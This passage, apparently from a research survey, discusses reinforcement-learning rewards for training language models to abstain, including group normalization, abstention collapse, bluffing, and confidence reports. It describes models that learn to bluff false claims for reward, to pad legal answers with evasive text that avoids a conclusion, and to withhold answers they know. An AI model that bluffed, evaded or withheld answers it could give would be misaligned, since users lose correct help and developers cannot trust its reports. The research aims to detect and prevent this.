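### How group normalization changes the penalty

GRPO adds another problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can cancel the effect of a larger penalty. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question and seven of them abstain. If the remaining response is wrong and λ is 4, its reward is −4 and the other seven rewards are 0. The average is −0.5, the standard deviation is about 1.32, and the wrong answer's advantage is (−4 + 0.5) / 1.32, or about −2.65. With λ = 9, the advantage is still −2.65 because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty. If the remaining response were correct instead, its advantage would be +2.65.

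Once answers are this rare, the training penalizes an error as much as it rewards a correct answer, whatever penalty λ the developer chose. This moves the threshold for answering from λ/(1 + λ) to one half. At λ = 4.5, Chow's threshold is about 0.82, but the training encourages the model to answer even when it has only a 51% chance of being right.

This only partly offsets the drift towards silence. On questions with a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.82, training discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. The model settles at roughly one answer per group, so the developer's choice of group size determines how often it abstains on these questions. Che and colleagues confirmed the change in the penalty by calculation and by training a four-parameter decision component on a frozen language model, but they did not test it by training a whole language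 model.

### The collapse in a language model

In their main experiment, Che and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions with a penalty of 4.5. They used a training method that does not divide by the standard deviation, so group normalization could not have caused the result. Each response had to begin with either an answer token or a refusal token, and the refusal token ended the response. About 80% of the training questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and it nearly always got the rest right.

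The researchers then looked at 500 other questions that the model could answer well. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 before training to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. By step 8,000 the median was at most 0.00002, and the push from the reward was exactly 0.

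A control run kept the hard questions in the training data but ignored their rewards. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, which confirms that the penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

The larger Qwen2.5-7B abstained more often than the smaller model at the start, on about half of the questions it could answer. It also collapsed within ten steps, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,300 and 7,900, the median returned to 1.0. The average recovered only to 0.65, so the model still mostly abstained on some questions it could answer. Stopping training at step 5,000 would have left either model almost never answering. The recovery occurred in a single run, and the smaller model did not recover within 8,000 steps.

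According to Che and colleagues, the collapse requires three conditions. Answering every training question must lose points on average, the questions must share the features that determine whether the model answers, and abstaining must be a separate action the model can choose during training. A developer can check the first condition before training by comparing the model's average accuracy with Chow's threshold. In a simulation with 55% average accuracy, the model collapsed at λ = 4.5 but not at λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%.

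### Does it happen with a penalty of 1, or in words?

Che and colleagues offer three reasons why these results may not conflict with *TruthRL*, which used a three-way reward without runaway abstention. First, *TruthRL* uses λ = 1, and group normalization cannot distort a penalty that is already 1. Second, its training questions may have been easy enough that answering earned more reward on average than abstaining, especially if the model could consult documents. Third, a rising average reward does not rule out a collapse, for the reasons given above.

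Even with a penalty of 1, models can learn to abstain too often. *KARL* applied the *TruthRL* reward to NaturalQuestions and found that models quickly learned to abstain, often on every question. In its main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B ended up abstaining on 83% of the questions and answering 12% correctly, about half as many as before training. *KARL* attributes this to the mix of responses early in training. Most of the groups that affect how often the model abstains contained only errors and abstentions, and abstaining always gets a positive advantage in such a group. Once the model abstains in every response to a question, all the rewards are equal, and it learns nothing more from that question.

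The models in *KARL* abstained in ordinary words, so a model can abstain too much without a special token. But it is not known whether the mechanism that Che and colleagues describe caused this. In their experiments, the model must choose between two tokens at a fixed position, and they say that free-form refusals remain untested. A written refusal can begin in many ways, and a sentence that starts like a refusal can still turn into an answer, so the probability of answering may not fall to 0 as easily. It might also fall just as far, since the three conditions can still hold when a model refuses in ordinary words.

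### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study what happens when a reward always pays for one kind of response without checking it. Suppose that a model has to judge whether a program works. It can say that the program is buggy and give an input on which it fails, which software can verify. It can also say that the program is correct, which no test can confirm. If the reward pays b points whenever tests do not disprove "correct", calling a buggy program correct is a bluff that always earns b when the tests miss the bug. Looking for a failing input earns r points, but only if the model finds one, which it does with probability p. The researchers predict that the model will stay honest if

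p × r / b > 1

and will otherwise learn to bluff. Abstaining fits the same formula. Adding λ to each of the usual scores gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so "I don't know" becomes the response that always pays. The condition then becomes p > λ/(1 + λ), which is Chow's rule applied to the model's average accuracy, and the bluff is a false claim of ignorance.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on grade-school math with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Before the training, the model was right on 70% of the problems it answered, so the formula predicts that it will keep answering as long as the penalty λ is below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 9, the model came to abstain on nearly all problems in both runs. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering in the only run, contrary to the formula's prediction.

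Improvement during training may explain this exception, since answering can become worthwhile if the model gets more accurate before it stops trying. The researchers tested this idea on a logic task by comparing the normal reward with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, at the rate the untrained model would have earned. The formula predicted a collapse in nine pairs of runs. All nine lottery runs collapsed, but five of the nine runs with the normal reward produced an honest model. The researchers did not run a lottery for abstention, so the explanation remains unconfirmed for the math problems.

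The result suggests starting with a large reward for honest attempts and reducing it once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic task, three runs with a small reward from the start ended with 20% to 47% honest responses, compared with 78% to 82% for three runs that started with a large one. For abstention, this would mean starting with a small penalty λ and raising it as accuracy improves, though nobody appears to have tried this. On the programming task, too large a reward caused the opposite error. When p × r was three times b, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

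### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward for abstaining is the same whether the model usually answers a question correctly or never does. *KARL* instead changes the reward according to the group of responses to a question. If at least one response is correct, correct answers earn 1 point, and both errors and abstentions lose 1. If none is correct, abstentions earn 1 point and errors lose 1. In a first stage of training, correct answers to some of the questions earn 1 point and all other responses earn 0, so groups with only errors and abstentions on those questions do not push the model towards abstaining. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on NaturalQuestions; the last two columns are calculated from the others.

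| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score per 100 questions, λ = 1 | Score per 100 questions, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only told to abstain if uncertain | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −182.5 |
| 1 point if correct, otherwise 0 | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −118.5 |
| Fixed three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | −11.1 |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −24.1 |

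*KARL* gives more correct answers than the fixed reward but also more wrong ones, so it is better only if λ is below 1.5. Under its reward, if one response in a group is right and the others are wrong, the model loses as much by abstaining as by answering wrongly, so it learns to guess even though it is usually wrong. At λ = 4, all four models score worse than one that always abstains.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained a search agent, a model that looks up information in several steps before it answers. A correct answer earned 1 point, an error 0, and abstaining a small reward. Without prior practice in searching, the agent learned to abstain on 99.9% of the questions when the reward for abstaining was just 0.05. By Chow's rule, it should have abstained only when its chance of being right was below 5%, and the same agent trained without this reward got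 49% of the questions right. Abstaining is much easier to learn than searching, so the agent probably settled on it before it had learned to search. An agent that had first practiced on 5,000 example searches abstained on only 24% of the questions, even with a reward of 0.2.

Their remedy sets a different reward for each question, based on how often an earlier version of the agent answered it correctly:

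reward for abstaining = 1 − (earlier success rate)^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value makes the agent answer more often. For a question with a success rate of 0.3, the reward for abstaining is 0.7 if γ is 1 but only about 0.21 if γ is 0.2. The training also lowers the reward whenever the agent abstains more often than expected.

With γ = 0.2, the practiced agent answered 52.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 55.2% without any reward for abstaining, while its selective accuracy rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. Per 100 questions, it lost about 2 correct answers and avoided about 16 errors. That tradeoff is worthwhile even if an error does much less harm than a correct answer does good. The agent also did better on both measures than the one with the fixed reward of 0.2 (48.8% and 64.9%). Without practice, the agent abstained on 25% of the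 questions instead of nearly all of them.

In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep the fixed three-way reward but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of abstaining, where p is the share of correct answers among the group's attempts. The advantage therefore rises by 1 if all attempts fail and falls by 1 if all succeed. Changing the reward itself would also change the group's average and standard deviation, and therefore the advantages of the correct and wrong answers. When the researchers tried that, accuracy fell slightly.

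*TIAR* improved only slightly on the fixed reward. Its F1 score for abstention was higher on 17 of 31 test sets, hardly more than chance would produce, and its average accuracy was almost the same. When the adjustment was 0.3 times as strong, both abstention and accuracy collapsed, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. All the results come from single training runs.

### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

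Che and colleagues recommend removing the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence report, a probability c that its answer is correct. The operator applies a threshold to the report later, when people use the system. The training reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which makes an honest report the best one. If an answer is correct with probability q, the push on c is 2(q − c), which becomes 0 only when the report is accurate. No factor shrinks it when the model rarely answers, because the model always answers.

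The term α × Y rewards correct answers. Without it, a model could increase its reward by getting more answers wrong. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 0.3 scores 0.79 on average from the Brier part of the reward, while a model that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1, because its reported confidence always matches the outcome. With α = 2, the first model scores 1.39 and the second still scores 1. Che and colleagues prove that α has to be greater than 1 to rule out this problem.

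They trained the same two models on the same mix of questions in this way. On questions that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could nearly always answer correctly, a threshold of 0.82 let through 47% of its answers before training and 78% to 81% after. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage with 94% accuracy in a single run. The operator can also change the threshold later without retraining, whereas a model trained to abstain at one penalty has that penalty built in.

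The method needs a reward that varies with reported confidence even below the threshold. When the researchers made the reward constant there in a simulation, the reported confidence values drifted up to the threshold and became less useful. The method also needs a grader that recognizes wrong answers. If a language model judge gives credit for vague answers, the reported confidence will be wrong to a similar extent.

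### What reported confidence measures

In these experiments, a small added component computed the reports from the model's internal state after the model had read the question, rather than the model stating them in words. An operator using a model through an API normally has to ask it for a number or a phrase, and such reports have a weakness.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. In a separate step, each model was shown its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this choice when they stated their confidence.

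Kumaran measured how well a model's stated confidence predicted whether its answer was correct and whether it later withheld that answer. The score is the probability that confidence is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, or higher for an answer the model gave than for one it withheld. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On average, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher at predicting the model's decision than at predicting correctness. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that did not reason before answering, token probabilities also separated correct from wrong answers better than stated confidence did (0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68).

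This gap could have a harmless explanation. If a model withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 60%, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, even if that confidence is only an imprecise estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If the rest were only imprecision, it should have predicted nothing, but it still predicted the model's decision (typically 0.64), though not whether the answer was correct (0.49). Part of a model's stated confidence thus seems to be a willingness to stand by the answer, whether or not it is right.

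The same pattern appeared inside Gemma 4 31B. A simple classifier using the model's activations just after its answer predicted whether the model would later withhold the answer with a score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. Kumaran also made the model withhold more or fewer answers by steering it along a direction associated with stated confidence.

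If an operator puts a threshold on an ordinary model's stated confidence, the resulting decisions may therefore be much the same as the model's own. This fits the PopQA test by Zong and colleagues, in which a threshold on Gemini's stated confidence worked no better than letting Gemini decide when to abstain.

Kumaran tested models as their developers had released them, whereas the remedy of Che and colleagues trains the report against actual correctness, so the finding does not refute the remedy. But it does mean that asking for a confidence score cannot replace that training. Che and colleagues cite Kumaran's result and say that they have not tested reports in words. Until someone does, an operator should compare stated confidence with a sample of checked answers before relying on it. Token probabilities are a good alternative for models that answer directly, but less so for models that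 reason first, where stated confidence was better at separating correct from wrong answers in four of seven comparisons.

### Evasive answers in prose

A model can also avoid answering without declining. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, with a prompt that told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward depended only on the number of legal citations, legal terms and words in the response, not on whether the answer was correct.

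| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a proper answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, of all 320 questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, of the answers given | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The trained model wrote longer, more legal-sounding text and rarely reached a conclusion. It probably kept its legal knowledge, since it was right at least as often as before when it did answer, though this comparison rests on only about 35 answers.

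Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, but the responses may simply have been cut off before the answer, which had to come last. Responses were limited to 256 tokens, and by the end of training most of them reached that limit. The researchers have not yet tested the trained model with a higher limit, which would show whether it had learned to avoid answering, and they trained it only once. Under either explanation, the reward caused the problem because it favored length and gave no credit for an answer.

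They suggest putting the answer first, limiting the reward for length, and rewarding correctness. The reward for correctness has to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 under their reward, and the trained model's responses scored about 1.0, so a correct short answer would need a bonus of more than 2 points to match them.

Human graders could have a similar effect. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants rated deliberately vague partial answers as more satisfying than any kind of refusal. A model trained on such ratings could learn to be vague, and its evasions would be harder to count than [IDK] tokens because nothing marks them. If the response format requires an answer field, software can detect evasions that leave it empty. In the legal experiment, a missing "Answer:" line revealed such evasions.

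### Has a model misused a token on purpose?

None of these studies reports a model that deliberately used an abstention token to avoid work or hide what it knew. The collapse that Che and colleagues observed follows from how the training changes probabilities and doesn't require intention. Zhang and colleagues describe "lazy refusal" in their search agents, but the term refers to behavior that the training rewarded.

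The closest evidence comes from Bottman and Oblomkov, who trained a classifier on the original model's activations to distinguish true from false statements. The classifier still scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the activations of models that had learned to bluff on the logic task, even though those models' responses no longer reflected the distinction. But the bluff was a false claim that a statement followed from the rules, not a false "I don't know", and the researchers did not run this test on the math problems.

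A developer can detect that a model is withholding knowledge without knowing whether it does so intentionally. The developer can force the model to answer a sample of the questions it declined, as Che and colleagues did, to see how many it could have answered. Repeating this at several points during training would reveal a collapse that doesn't show up in the average reward.
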